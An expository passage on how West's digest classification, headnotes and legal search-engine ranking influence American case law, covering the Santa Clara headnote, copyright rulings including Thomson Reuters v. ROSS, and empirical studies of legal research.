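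The 2021 dialogue goes further. Its main example is a dispute over a Mexican American studies programme in Tucson, Arizona, which state legislators tried to abolish. The professor suggests that an indexer might file the case under "School curricula—un-American" or under "educational discrimination—remedies for". Rodrigo and the professor conclude that people first want something and then look for the terms that will help them get it. They also doubt that more or narrower headings would always produce better law, since opponents can use a new heading too. On this view, an editor's choice can help one side, but much of the influence comes from what the reader already wanted.

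### Do the headings follow the cases?

Dabney's main reply was literary warrant, the rule that an indexer creates a heading only for a subject already present in the literature. The librarian E. Wyndham Hulme had set out the principle by 1911, and Dabney said that West's classifiers follow it rather than invent subjects that ought to exist. If the result looks conservative, he argued, that is because case law rests on precedent. The scheme also keeps headings that have fallen out of use, so that a lawyer can revive an old idea.

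Yet in the same article Dabney wrote that an idea with no counterpart in the Key Number System "becomes an unthinkable thought", and that leaving an idea out of the system can discourage people from considering it. Custer thought this contradicted literary warrant. He reasoned that headings containing every idea in the cases couldn't leave any out, and that if some ideas were missing, the classifiers were deciding which ideas count.

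The two statements are compatible because new headings take time to appear. Under literary warrant, editors may add a heading only when enough cases exist, and until then lawyers have to use the old list. In the meantime, the missing heading could make a new idea harder to find, even if every editor followed the rule. It could also slow the growth of the literature that would justify the heading, because lawyers who can't find the early cases are less likely to rely on them, and courts then have fewer occasions to develop the point. Nobody has measured how long such delays lasted or whether they had this effect.

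Literary warrant also leaves editors a good deal of freedom. It requires a subject to have cases behind it, but cases about defective dogs can support a heading under Sales and another under Animals. The Court's opinion in *Brown* justified a heading on race in schools but did not determine whether it belonged under equal protection or education. So Dabney has a good answer to the charge that West's editors made up legal ideas, but a weaker one to the charge that they chose among several groupings the cases would have supported and that lawyers then grew used to their choice.

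Dabney also had a professional interest in the answer. He worked for the company, and Thomson/West published Danner and Houdek's collection *Legal information and the development of American law* (2008), which reprinted his essay alongside other papers on Berring's work. But his interest could favor either answer. Dabney said both that the company's headings merely reflect the law, which a company may want to hear, and that they bring out which ideas are important, which it may want to tell customers.

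### Schanck's objections and the Kansas survey

In 1990, Peter Schanck argued that key numbers, headnotes and indexes had little or no effect on the content of American law or on how lawyers understood it. He gave four reasons: lawyers use several research tools, they search by facts more than by doctrine, they forget the headings once they have found the cases, and many never open a digest. His article contained little data. Richard Danner later called for more research on the question, and Custer responded with a postal survey.

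Custer wrote to 526 lawyers in Douglas County, Kansas, including teachers at the University of Kansas law school, and received 121 replies (23 per cent), 90 from practitioners and 31 from law teachers. Schanck, one of Custer's mentors, had suggested the kinds of question that would test his own claims. Custer acknowledges this, but it means the survey was not an independent test.

The replies support Schanck's claim that lawyers use many tools. All but three of the people who listed their tools named more than one. Digests came third, with 56 users, after annotated codes (89) and law reviews (82). A lawyer who consults a treatise and a law review also sees how other people classify the law, which should reduce the influence of any one scheme. This objection is weaker against Berring than against a claim about West alone, because he believed law schools, treatises and digests all shared the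 same inherited categories.

Schanck was also right that many lawyers do without digests, at least in Douglas County around 2009. Only 46 per cent of respondents said they used West's digests, and 14 per cent said they used them frequently. Custer suspects these numbers might be inaccurate, since some people may have had other publishers' digests in mind, while others may have used West's classification online without knowing it.

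The evidence on facts and doctrines is more mixed. Of the 56 people who used West's digests, 20 preferred the word index, five preferred to start from the outline of topics, and 31 used both. Most of those who answered a further question about the word index used it to look up both facts and legal concepts. Custer counts this as support for Schanck. But West's editors also compiled the word index, and every entry in it leads to a key number. A lawyer who looks up "dogs" doesn't have to choose a doctrine herself, but she still ends up under a heading that someone at West chose.

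Schanck's last reason was his belief that lawyers read through the cases under several numbers and pay little attention to the names of the categories, so that by the end the structure is "long forgotten". Custer found that 38 of the 56 digest users did scan all or most of the cases under several numbers. Custer concluded that they ignored the structure, but his question did not cover that. A lawyer who reads every case under a number has let West's editors choose which cases she reads together, whether or not she remembers the category's name. Also, 35 of the 56 said they paid attention to the headnotes and used them.

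Custer also asked whether respondents think first of the traditional first-year courses when they think of areas of law. Forty-one per cent did, and he took that as evidence against Dabney because most did not. The figure is weak evidence about West's influence either way, since people who think in terms of Contracts and Torts may have learned to at law school, and people who don't may still have absorbed the same divisions.

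One respondent briefly made Berring's argument, writing that if precedent binds lawyers and has "one true organization", lawyers will inevitably think in terms of that structure. Another remarked that West had been great for the nineteenth and early twentieth century. Custer concluded that the Key Number System and the law do not influence each other, which goes well beyond what a survey of research habits can support. He asked people which tools they used and how, which concerns the first step in any such influence, but he did not compare the arguments of those who used the digest with those of people who didn't.

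### Why a survey from 2009 cannot settle the question

Berring's claim was mainly about the print era. As Danner (2014) summarises it in *Influences of the Digest Classification System*, West's digests gave practising lawyers a "paradigm for thinking about the law itself" until online systems arrived in the 1970s. Nobody could search the full text of cases in 1940, but lawyers had been able to do so for more than thirty years when Custer sent out his questionnaire. Of the 101 respondents who answered a question about online research, 89 used free-text searching at least occasionally.

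In Custer's survey, 54 per cent of respondents did not use West's digests, but this is almost no evidence of how much earlier generations of lawyers relied on them. Lawyers may have given up a tool on which the profession once depended, as Berring said they were doing. Berring, who had described the old conceptual universe as "dying" nine years earlier, would have predicted low digest use in 2009. Schanck would have predicted it too, so the result can't decide between their opposing theories.

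A few respondents had worked in the earlier period. One had practised since 1948, used only print, and found Hatcher's Digest, a state publication, the most useful for Kansas law. Another graduated in 1972 and called computer research "foreign to me". Interviews with many such lawyers while they were still alive might have revealed how they used the digest in the 1950s and 1960s. But people can't reliably report influences they don't notice, and Berring's main point was that users had stopped noticing this one.

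West's headings could also influence the law after lawyers stopped using them. If the headings led judges in 1920 to treat some group of cases as a single doctrine, later judges would have read those opinions, professors would have taught the doctrine, and a lawyer in 2009 could have learned it without ever opening a digest. A historian would have to read the opinions to find out whether that happened.

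### What a historical test could look like

A historian could test Berring's view against Dabney's by choosing a doctrine that existed in scattered cases before West gave it a heading, then comparing opinions written before and after the heading was added. If judges in different states began to cite one another's cases, describe the problem in the same words and treat the cases as one group only after the heading appeared, that would support Berring. If they had already been doing all this, the editors were following the courts, as Dabney said.

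Product liability would be a promising subject. In the early 1950s a lawyer who wanted decisions about injuries from chemical products had to look under Negligence, Poisons, Druggists, Explosives and the warranty numbers in Sales. West has since created a separate Products Liability topic. The historian could count how often courts deciding poison cases cited explosives cases, and see whether the number rose before the new topic appeared or only afterwards. A citation across the old boundaries suggests that a judge saw a common problem in cases the digest still classified separately. Such citations are closer to evidence of judges' reasoning than a bare citation count is, though she would still have to read a sample of the opinions to see how the judges used the cases.

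A simple before-and-after comparison would not be enough. Courts changed product liability law a great deal in the 1960s, and they might have cited more widely whatever West did. The historian would need comparison doctrines that were growing at a similar rate but did not get a new heading in the same years. If $H$ is the average rate of cross-boundary citation for doctrines that received a heading and $C$ the rate for the comparison doctrines, the estimate is

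$$(H_{\text{after}} - H_{\text{before}}) - (C_{\text{after}} - C_{\text{before}})$$

Literary warrant makes such comparisons harder. If editors add headings when a doctrine is taking off, the doctrines in the first group would have grown faster anyway, and the formula would overstate the effect of the headings. The historian should check whether the two groups were growing at similar rates for some years before the change. Better still, she could look for headings whose timing was partly accidental. If West mostly revised its scheme when it began a new series of the digest, a doctrine that matured just after a revision had to wait years for its heading, while a similar one that matured just before did not. Differences between the two would be hard to explain by the merits of the doctrines.

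State digests offer another comparison. If Hatcher's used different headings from West's, Kansas judges and lawyers who relied on it would have found the same kinds of case grouped differently than their neighbours in Missouri did. Comparing opinions from the two states on similar facts could then show whether the grouping influenced them. Kansas lawyers could also buy West's digest, so any difference between the states would probably understate the effect.

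A study of West's influence should not lack data. In *Using the West Key Number System*, Silverstein (2016) studied 8,113 cases on the interpretation of contracts without classifying any by hand, because West's editors had already done so. He tested whether people litigate more over the meaning of contracts where courts look beyond the written text, and found no significant difference on thirteen of his fourteen measures. A study of West's own influence could not rely on the key numbers so heavily, because searching by them would miss the relevant cases that editors had filed elsewhere. A historian would have to find cases by searching the full text and then look up each one's heading in the printed digest of the time. Westlaw's record of former key numbers, like the three that *Brown* has had, would help her trace changes in classification.

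## Headnotes: private summaries of public law

West's editors attach key numbers to headnotes, so someone has to summarize each point of law before anyone can classify it. A lawyer who relies on the headnote without checking the opinion may mistake the summary for the court's ruling. The most famous American example comes from a tax dispute over railway fences.

### The fences and the Fourteenth Amendment

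California's constitution of 1879 let most landowners subtract mortgage debt from the taxable value of their property, but railway companies could not. The Southern Pacific Railroad refused to pay the tax. It argued, among other things, that the state had denied it equal protection of the laws, which the Fourteenth Amendment guarantees to "any person". The states had ratified that amendment in 1868 chiefly to protect formerly enslaved people. In 1883 Justice Stephen Field, sitting with a lower federal court, the Circuit Court for the District of California, agreed with the railroad. West printed his ruling, which covered six such tax cases, as *County of Santa Clara v. Southern Pac. R. Co*.

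The Supreme Court upheld the result in 1886, in *Santa Clara County v. Southern Pacific Railroad*, but for a much narrower reason. Justice John Marshall Harlan explained that a state board had included the fences along the track in its valuation, though only the counties could assess fences. Nobody could separate the fences' value from the rest, so the whole assessment failed. Because that settled the case, Harlan wrote, the Court did not need to consider "any other questions".

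J. C. Bancroft Davis, the Court's reporter of decisions, nevertheless opened his headnote by stating that the defendant corporations are persons under the equal protection clause. He had some basis for this, because Chief Justice Morrison Waite had told the lawyers before they began that the Court did not want to hear argument on whether the clause applied to these corporations. "We are all of opinion that it does," Waite said, and Davis printed that remark too. But a remark from the bench before argument is not part of a ruling, and the Court had decided the case without needing to resolve whether the clause applied.

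### From remark to settled law

In *Minneapolis & St. Louis Railway v. Beckwith* (1889), Field wrote for the Court that corporations are persons under the Fourteenth Amendment and that the Court had "so held" in *Santa Clara*. He cited the page of Davis's report that contains Waite's remark. In 1896 Harlan called the point settled and listed *Santa Clara* among his authorities, although his own opinion in that case had avoided the question.

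Companies lost both *Beckwith* and a similar case the year before, so the Court could concede corporate personhood without changing either result. In 1897 a railway won on equal protection grounds when the Court struck down a Texas law that made only railways pay certain opponents' legal fees. By then the Court described corporate personhood as well settled and gave little argument for it.

Even critics treated the remark as a decision. Justice Hugo Black, who wanted the Court to abandon the doctrine, wrote in 1938 that it had "decided" the matter in 1886. Justice William Douglas complained in 1949 that nobody had given any history, logic or reason for it. The Court cited *Santa Clara* for the point again in 1978. EBSCO's *Santa Clara County v. Southern Pacific Railroad Co*, a current reference article, attributes an opinion in the case to Waite, although he did not write one.

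These citations are good evidence that a report's editorial matter can influence what courts cite. They are weaker evidence that it changed the justices' minds, because Field and Harlan had both sat on the case and knew what their colleagues thought. Davis gave them something to cite for a view they already held. Later judges and lawyers, by contrast, had only the report.

### What Davis chose

Davis's letters suggest that he did not plant the point, though some writers have suspected him because he had once been president of a small railway company. In May 1886 he asked Waite whether he had recorded the remark correctly. Waite replied that the note was accurate enough and left it to Davis whether to print anything, "inasmuch as we avoided meeting the constitutional question in the decision". C. Peter Magrath, in his 1963 biography of Waite, thought that without Davis the case would have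 disappeared among thousands of dull tax cases.

Waite's reply concerned the remark. Davis seems to have gone further on his own by restating the remark as a headnote, in the form lawyers expect for a ruling. He may simply have thought the profession would want to know where the Court stood.

The Court had appointed Davis, and his volumes were its official reports, so the episode is only partly about private choice. It is better evidence of the influence that anyone who writes a summary can have, whether publicly or privately employed.

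### Would corporations have won anyway?

The justices would very probably have treated corporations as persons without Davis's headnote. Waite reported that the Court was unanimous, and Field had already ruled for the railways in California. In 1888, in *Pembina Mining Co. v. Pennsylvania*, Field wrote that "person" undoubtedly included a private corporation. His reason, that a corporation is an association of individuals with a common purpose, did not depend on Davis. Karlan, in *Me, Inc*, says the Court "casually affirmed" the railroad's position in *Santa Clara* and stresses how certain the justices were.

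But their certainty was fairly new. William Woods, one of the nine justices in 1886, had ruled as a circuit judge in 1870 that corporations were not persons under the amendment. In 1882 Roscoe Conkling, a former member of the congressional committee that drafted the amendment, had told the Court that the drafters had corporations in mind. The historian Howard Jay Graham later showed that the committee's records gave Conkling's claim little support. So the question deserved an argument, and the justices might have had to write one if they couldn't cite *Santa Clara*.

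The legal historian Morton Horwitz (1985) argued that the point looked much less radical in 1886 than it does now. On his account, lawyers then were protecting the property of a company's shareholders, and the idea of the corporation as a being with its own rights became influential only afterward. Later cases fit this reading fairly well. In 1906 the Court held that the "liberty" in the amendment belongs to natural persons, not artificial ones, so Davis's headnote had not given companies every right a person has.

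Harkins, in *The Uneasy Relationship of Hobby Lobby, Conestoga Wood, the Affordable Care Act*, calls the corporate person a "historical myth" that still troubles the legal system. He has a point if the myth is that the Court reasoned its way to the doctrine in *Santa Clara*. But Davis's headnote probably had little effect on whether courts adopted the doctrine. It may have had more effect on the quality of their reasoning, since a citation replaced an explanation that courts and critics could have examined.

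### Detroit Timber

The Court eventually rejected one of its headnotes. In *United States v. Detroit Timber & Lumber Co.* (1906), a dispute over timber land that the government said speculators had obtained by fraud, the government's lawyers relied on the headnote to a 1900 case. Davis had also been the reporter for that case. Justice David Brewer replied that a headnote is "simply the work of the Reporter, giving his understanding of the decision", and that this one misread the decision.

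The Court now prints a warning that cites *Detroit Timber* at the top of the summary it issues with each opinion. The warning identifies which text has authority, but lawyers can still read the summary first. *Detroit Timber*, decided in 1906, also came too late to limit the influence of the *Santa Clara* headnote, because by then the justices could cite several of their own later opinions for corporate personhood.

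Brewer noted that some states had a different rule. In Ohio, for example, the supreme court judges wrote the headnotes themselves, and for many years lawyers treated them as the court's statement of the law. Authorship affected a headnote's authority there, and it also determined who owned the headnote.

### Who owns the opinion and the note above it

Henry Wheaton, the Supreme Court's reporter from 1816 to 1827, sold expensive volumes full of his own notes. His successor, Richard Peters, condensed the Court's twenty-five earlier volumes into six, and Wheaton sued him. In *Wheaton v. Peters* (1834) the Court held that no reporter can have a copyright in its opinions and that the judges cannot give him one. It said Wheaton might hold a copyright in the notes and summaries he had written, if he had completed the formalities copyright then required.

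Two Supreme Court cases from late 1888 made the division clearer. In *Banks v. Manchester*, a publisher with exclusive rights to Ohio's decisions sued a journal that had reprinted some of them. The Court held that nobody could own what judges write in their official work, including Ohio's judge-written headnotes. A month later, in *Callaghan v. Myers*, it upheld a copyright in Illinois reports whose headnotes the state's reporter had written. So whether a headnote could be copyrighted depended on who wrote it, even when the wording was nearly identical.

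The Court followed the same principle in *Georgia v. Public.Resource.Org* (2020). LexisNexis, the company behind the LEXIS database, had written notes for Georgia's official code, including summaries of court decisions, under a contract with a state commission. When a nonprofit posted the annotated code online, the state sued. The justices ruled for the nonprofit, five to four. They reasoned that the commission worked for the legislature, and that legislators, like judges, cannot hold copyright in what they write in their official role.

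Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that someone reading Georgia's free "economy-class" code would see laws without any hint that the state's highest court had held important parts of them unconstitutional, while a paying reader would learn this from the notes. This is a strong argument that summaries can be necessary for understanding the law, and it also applies to West's headnotes. But the Court's test depends on who wrote the notes, not on how useful they are, and West's editors are neither judges nor legislators.

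### Page numbers and a merger

For much of the twentieth century, West also had some control over how lawyers cited the law. Courts expected citations to the volume and page of West's reporters, so a rival that published the same opinions had to include West's page numbers for its version to be useful. In 1986 a federal appeals court agreed with West that LEXIS had probably infringed West's copyright by inserting those numbers, and LEXIS then took a licence.

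The Canadian company Thomson agreed to buy West in 1996 for about $3.4 billion. Thomson already owned Lawyers Co-operative, West's old rival and the publisher of *American Law Reports*, so the purchase put the comprehensive and the selective traditions under one owner. The Justice Department and seven states sued and settled at once through a consent decree, which required Thomson to sell more than fifty publications and license West's page numbers to competitors for a fee. The judge reviewing the deal objected that the licence might make rivals pay for something West did not own, but approved a revised version the following year. Thomson kept West's headnotes and the Key Number System.

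The federal appeals court in New York bore out the judge's doubt in 1998, in *Matthew Bender v. West*. It held that a rival could insert West's page numbers because they followed mechanically from where the text fell. In a companion ruling, it let HyperLaw, a small publisher of legal CD-ROMs, copy the opinions from West's volumes along with West's minor additions, such as lawyers' names and extra citations. West argued that its editors had used judgement in adding these. Judge Dennis Jacobs answered that "the creative is the enemy of the true" for an editor of judicial opinions, who aims above all at faithfulness.

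HyperLaw had agreed to leave out the headnotes and key numbers, so Jacobs did not have to decide who owned them. After *Matthew Bender*, the headnotes and key numbers were the most valuable part of a West report that a competitor still could not safely copy.

### What neutral citation and open case law left private

Some courts removed the need for West's page numbers. Under a neutral citation system, a court numbers its decisions each year and the paragraphs within them, so "2020 ND 15, ¶ 7" would mean the seventh paragraph of the North Dakota Supreme Court's fifteenth decision of 2020. Louisiana adopted a public format in the mid-1990s and more than a dozen states followed with their own systems, but federal courts mostly did not. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, an opinion about West's copyrights, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) cited earlier federal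 cases by West's volume and page.

Neutral citation is of little use to someone who cannot get the decisions. Harvard's law library solved much of that problem with its Caselaw Access Project, which scanned about 40,000 volumes of reports and put more than six million decisions online in 2018. The start-up Ravel Law paid for much of the scanning in return for commercial rights. LexisNexis soon bought Ravel, and bulk use of most of the collection was limited until 2024.

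Harvard removed the headnotes from volumes still under copyright. Anyone may now copy headnotes published before 1931, because their American copyright has expired, but these don't cover recent rulings. A new research company can therefore get millions of opinions for little or nothing, but it must write its own summaries, do without them, or find some way to use West's.

### How ROSS used the headnotes

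Three computer science students at the University of Toronto founded ROSS Intelligence to build a search engine that answered questions in plain English. As Montgomery-Reeves describes it, ROSS had about ten million opinions, and its software replied with passages from them rather than writing its own text. ROSS first had to train the software to identify which passages were good answers. Thomson Reuters, by then West's parent company, had refused to license its products to ROSS, according to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model on Copyrighted*.

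ROSS hired a contractor, LegalEase, to write about 25,000 training memos. Each contained a legal question and four to six passages from opinions, which the drafters labelled "great", "good", "topical" or "irrelevant". They turned thousands of Westlaw headnotes into questions because this was an easy way to write the questions. The passage they labelled "great" was most often the one Westlaw had linked to the headnote.

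Thomson Reuters sued ROSS in 2020. ROSS, which has since shut down, had advertised itself as a rival to Westlaw at similar prices. Its software might have made research faster, but the case was between two paid tools.

### Copyright in a faithful summary

In *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991), the Supreme Court denied copyright to an alphabetical telephone directory because a work needs at least a little creativity to qualify. Judge Stephanos Bibas at first thought a jury should decide whether the headnotes were creative enough. In February 2025 he reversed himself and held that 2,243 of them were original as a matter of law. Jenner & Block's *Court Decides That Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training* explains that he treated the threshold as "extremely low" and held the Key Number System original too.

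In a passage that the ABA Journal quotes, Bibas compared the editor to a sculptor. Nobody holds copyright in a block of marble or a judicial opinion, but a sculptor holds copyright in the figure she carves. On this view, "even a headnote taken verbatim from an opinion is a carefully chosen fraction", and the originality lies in choosing which words, out of thousands, state the important point.

An expert for ROSS had identified 2,830 headnotes whose matching memo questions closely resembled the headnote and differed significantly from the opinion. Bibas compared the texts and found copying beyond reasonable dispute for 2,243 of them. When a headnote repeats the judge's sentence, a question that resembles the headnote also resembles the opinion, so the resemblance cannot prove that the headnote was copied. The 2,243 therefore overrepresent headnotes that depart from the judge's wording, and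 we cannot use them to estimate how often West's editors do so across their whole collection.

The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Delaware and neighbouring states, affirmed his ruling on 29 September 2026. Writing for all three judges, Montgomery-Reeves held that the headnotes were original because editors had to choose which legal issue each would cover, which facts and reasoning to include, and how to state the point briefly and accurately. TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) quotes her conclusion that these decisions show the "requisite minimal 'creative spark'". She did not rule on the Key Number System because ROSS had not challenged its originality in its briefs.

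ROSS also lost on fair use, the rule that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Judges weigh factors including the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original. ROSS had used the headnotes to build a direct competitor for much the same purpose, and the court called this "minimally transformative at best". ROSS's users never saw the headnotes, but that did not change the result.

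The same court had reached a different result in April, in a case about building codes. Law360's *3rd Circuit* (2026) reports that the court thought an online platform would probably succeed in defending its copying as fair use. Both sides in the ROSS appeal then claimed that the ruling supported them, according to LawSites' *Each Side Claims the Same Recent Ruling Supports Its Position*. The results are easier to reconcile given that builders must obey a code the state has adopted, whereas headnotes are not binding.

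### Accurate and original at once

Goldman, in *Some Comments on Today's Thomson Reuters v. Ross Copyright Ruling*, found the comparison of headnote writing to carving marble "wholly unpersuasive". Unlike a sculptor, who can carve anything, a headnote writer has to match the opinion. Two competent editors should therefore produce much the same sentence, and an editor can mostly be more creative only by being less accurate. Goldman thought copyright should either not cover such sentences or cover them very narrowly under the merger doctrine, which denies protection when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways.

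Authors Alliance's *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* (2025) makes a similar argument. It prints a headnote beside the judge's text and finds that the headnote is mostly copied words and simple paraphrase. Six legal research platforms took the same position in a brief on appeal, according to Stanford Law School's *Juelsgaard Clinic Urges Court to Protect Innovation in Legal Search* (2025). These critics also had a stake in the outcome. Frank (2025) acknowledges in *Free Law Project and Legal Tech Innovators File Amicus Brief* that the case would affect whether new research tools could compete.

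West's instructions support both sides. Editors should generally follow the court's language and keep a headnote to 800 characters where possible, which leaves little room for invention. But each headnote must make sense to someone who has not read the opinion, so the editor has to decide how much background to include. The editor who joined two of the Court's sentences in the *Brown* headnote also did more than copy.

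Goldman argues persuasively that two editors who decide to state the same point will probably word it similarly. But they may choose different points. Most careful readers of Harlan's opinion in *Santa Clara* would have written a headnote about who may assess fences, while Davis put the Constitution first. A lawyer who reads the opinion can easily correct a clumsy headnote. But if the editor writes no headnote for a point, nobody will find it through the digest, and a lawyer who needs it may never open the case.

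Thomson Reuters won copyright in its headnotes because its editors exercise judgement in writing them, while lawyers buy its product partly because they trust the headnotes to report accurately what judges decided. The legal standard for originality is so low that a headnote can meet it without distorting the decision. But an accurate headnote is not necessarily neutral, because an editor's choice among several accurate points can affect which argument a lawyer notices.

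How much these editorial choices matter depends on how much editors differ, which researchers could measure. LexisNexis publishes its own headnotes, generally in the court's words, for many of the same opinions. A researcher could count the points picked by both companies, by only one, and by neither in several hundred of these cases. If the lists nearly matched, lawyers would have good reason to trust either company, and Goldman's argument would be stronger. Large differences would help Thomson Reuters' copyright claim but would also mean that its headnotes are a less complete guide than lawyers may assume.

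ROSS's engineers had relied on the editors' judgement in a less visible way. When drafters labelled Westlaw's linked passage "great", they turned a West editor's decision about where an opinion states its point into an example of a correct answer. Thomson Reuters also trained WestSearch Plus, one of its own AI search functions, on the headnotes. A lawyer using ROSS would have read only judges' words, in passages picked by software that had learned partly from West's editors.

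## Legal search engines and AI legal research tools

Lawyers were using software to find cases long before ROSS. LexisNexis opened its full-text database to the public in 1973, and for many years lawyers who searched it wrote their own rules for what counted as a match. A lawyer could ask for every opinion in which "isolated" appeared within five words of "firearm", and the computer returned only those opinions, so she knew exactly why each case was on her list.

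Newer databases rank their results instead. The lawyer with the musket case can type a few words, and the software sorts hundreds of opinions by estimated relevance. Susan Nevelow Mart (2017), in *The Algorithm as a Human Artifact*, lists some of the decisions programmers must make first, such as whether a case may appear if it lacks one of the words, how close together the words must be, which synonyms the software adds, and which strings of words it treats as a legal phrase. If the software isn't programmed to recognize that "single" can mean "isolated", a ruling on a single sale may end up far down the list. Lawyers could read a digest's headings and question the editor's choices, but they can't see the software's list of synonyms.

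Programmers given the same job can settle such questions very differently. Mart describes an experiment in which Lisa Shay and colleagues gave three groups of programmers the data from one car's driving and asked them to automate enforcement of the speed limit. Depending on the program, the driver would have received between zero and 661 tickets. The groups' different instructions explain part of the gap, but the programmers also made assumptions that nobody had asked for.

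Omissions from a database also became harder to see. In *Kennedy v. Louisiana* (2008), the Supreme Court struck down the death penalty for child rape. A blogger then pointed out that Congress had authorised that penalty in military law two years earlier, which neither the lawyers nor the justices had noticed. Kuh suggests that researchers had come to depend on a database called "All Federal Cases", which did not include military cases. This may explain the oversight, but they had missed a statute, which a database of cases would have revealed only indirectly. The Court refused to rehear the case and said that the military penalty did not affect its reasoning.

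### Twenty students and a frightened tenant

Kuh had based her predictions about online research on general psychology, so she and Stefan Krieger, a colleague at Hofstra University's law school, then watched people do it. In *Accessing Law*, Krieger and Kuh (2014) gave twenty law students the same problem. A woman in New York has just renewed her lease when she hears that the man next door is a convicted rapist. Her landlord says he cannot break the man's lease, and she wants to know her options. Ten students used only books and ten used only Westlaw or Lexis. They had up to eighty minutes and thought aloud while assistants recorded what they searched for and opened.

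No precedent settled the question. The closest was a 2007 case about a family with young children who moved out after a sex offender moved in next door. The court held that the landlord had no power to evict him, but that his presence broke the lease's promise of "quiet enjoyment".

| | Print (10 students) | Online (10 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Searches framed by a legal concept | 32 (62%) | 34 (22%) |
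| Searches framed by facts | 5 (10%) | 101 (64%) |
| Searches of one chosen source | 15 (29%) | 23 (15%) |
| Secondary sources opened | 131 (88%) | 36 (22%) |
| Cases opened | 3 (2%) | 98 (60%) |
| Statutes and regulations opened | 15 (10%) | 29 (18%) |

Part of this difference comes from the medium. A print researcher needs a treatise, digest or other secondary source to find a case, whereas an online search brings up the cases first.

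The percentages also make the online students look less interested in legal concepts than they were. They ran 34 concept searches, two more than the print group, as well as about a hundred searches on facts. Still, three of the ten online students never searched by concept, while every print student did so at least once. One online student half-remembered the warranty of habitability, a landlord's duty to keep a home fit to live in. She typed "habituality" and within about seven minutes ran ten searches, nearly all on words like "evict", "felon" and "tenant". A printed table of contents might have given her the right word. The print students scanned an index or table of contents 26 times, compared with six times for the online group.

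The groups reached fairly similar conclusions despite these different routes. All ten print students and seven of the online students mentioned landlord and tenant law. Three print students and five online students mentioned tort, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence. The largest gap was in the rules on registered sex offenders, which six print students and two online students mentioned. With ten students in each group, that gap is only weak evidence of a real difference. Krieger and Kuh did not grade the answers, so we can't tell which group would have served the client better. They suspect that some online students came across a large body of cases about landlords whose tenants had been injured by intruders, and got lost in it.

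The students were also not assigned at random. Krieger and Kuh put students in the print group only if they had experience of print research beyond the compulsory first-year course, for example from editing a law journal. Such students might start with a treatise whatever medium they used. An earlier experiment by Lee Peoples, which Krieger and Kuh summarise, also suggests caution. His 28 students did slightly better with print digests on questions about facts and slightly better with electronic searches on questions about rules, the reverse of what one would expect if online research pulled people away from legal rules.

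The experiment had few students, but the differences in what they opened were large enough to be good evidence that moving from books to databases changes what people read. The experiment is much weaker evidence that the move changes how they reason.

### The same search in six databases

Mart, who directed the law library at the University of Colorado, compared Westlaw, Lexis Advance, Fastcase, Google Scholar, Ravel and Casetext. She and her research assistants ran fifty searches in each and recorded the first ten results each time, 3,000 in all. She limited each search to the published opinions of a particular federal jurisdiction, so that all six programs searched almost the same documents. One search was "job performance racial classification constitutional".

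On average, 40 per cent of the cases in a database's top ten appeared in none of the others, and just under 7 per cent appeared in all six. By her figures, a typical search produced about 36 different cases across the six lists, compared with ten if the databases had agreed perfectly. William Yao, writing for the Harvard Library Innovation Lab, notes that between Westlaw and Lexis alone, 72 per cent of the cases appeared in only one. Many American lawyers rely mainly on one of these two.

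Mart's conclusion that there is "hardly any overlap" depends on how much overlap one expected. The first query on her list matched from 25 to 1,730 opinions, depending on the database. If six programs each drew ten cases at random from a pool of 900, about one in twenty of a program's picks would appear on at least one other list. In her study, six in ten did. The engineers therefore agreed far more than chance would predict, although they still showed their customers quite different cases.

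Some of the disagreement was over cases that a lawyer would reject at a glance. The assistants judged 67 per cent of Westlaw's top ten results relevant, 57 per cent of Lexis's, and between 40 and 45 per cent of those from the other four. The assistants agreed with each other only moderately (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.50 out of 1). Mart warns against reading too much into the percentages, since a list with the two leading cases on a point may be more useful than one with eight that only touch on it.

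Mart can only speculate about why the two oldest companies did best, but they had the most data on past users and the most editorial material to draw on. In an earlier study she found that 62 per cent of cases retrieved through Key Numbers were relevant, against 37 per cent for Lexis's topics, which computers had largely assigned. That suggests West's editors still help people find cases. But her assistants were law students, who learn the subject in much the same categories that West uses, and they may have recognised a case as relevant more easily when it fitted those categories. Mart wonders whether the newer databases offer something outside West's nineteenth-century scheme.

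Rankings also change while the law stays the same. Mart searched four databases for "right to receive information" in 2013 and again in 2016. Seven of Lexis's ten results were new the second time, though all seven cases had been in the database in 2013. All ten of Fastcase's results were new, but only two had been decided since 2013. Google Scholar returned the same ten cases in a different order. The order of search steps could also change the results. In one Westlaw search of a Michigan federal court, Mart got 2,920 cases when she chose the court first and four when she searched first and filtered afterwards.

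### From different lists to different law

These results show that design matters, because six teams with nearly the same documents and the same aim showed their users different cases. If lawyers tend to stop after the first page, as most people do on the web, the editorial choice changes what they see. But Mart examined only the lists of results, not how lawyers used them.

A lawyer has many ways to find a case that one list omits. Krieger and Kuh's online students ran 158 searches on a single problem, about sixteen each. Opinions also cite other opinions, so a lawyer who finds one good case can follow its citations to cases that the software ranked low. In a survey of legal researchers that the Harvard Library Innovation Lab post cites, most respondents used more than one database.

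The opposing lawyer has every reason to look for cases the first lawyer missed, and judges and their clerks do their own research. In *Citation Stickiness*, Bennardo and Chew (2019) examined 325 federal appeals court decisions, which cited 7,552 cases. More than half of those cases did not appear in the parties' briefs. Some were probably stock citations for familiar rules, but judges clearly do not rely only on what the lawyers found.

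If different lawyers use different databases, the databases' preferences for old or new cases may also partly cancel out across the profession. In Mart's study, Google Scholar returned the largest share of older cases, while Westlaw, Fastcase and Casetext favoured recent ones. In the print era, West's digest had few rivals to offset its quirks. But the number of independent databases has fallen since Mart's study, because LexisNexis bought Ravel and, in 2023, Thomson Reuters bought Casetext.

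This offsetting works only where the rankings differ. All six databases favoured prominent or frequently cited cases in some way, so offsetting does not remove that preference.

### Do well-cited cases come first?

Westlaw's software draws on its record of which cases cite which. Ravel also assessed the citation network, while Casetext and Fastcase counted citations. Lexis Advance gave weight to what the company called the "landmarkness" of a case, and two researchers whom Mart cites concluded that Google Scholar gave citation counts the most weight. Using citations makes sense in a system of precedent, where courts often cite a case because it is the authority on the point, and a lawyer who misses the leading case has made a serious mistake.

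A case may also be well cited because it is easy to find. If software lists well-cited cases first, lawyers will find them even more easily. On arXiv, papers that reached the top of the daily list by luck later collected more citations. A court decision at the top of search results could benefit in the same way, and its advantage might last for years rather than a day.

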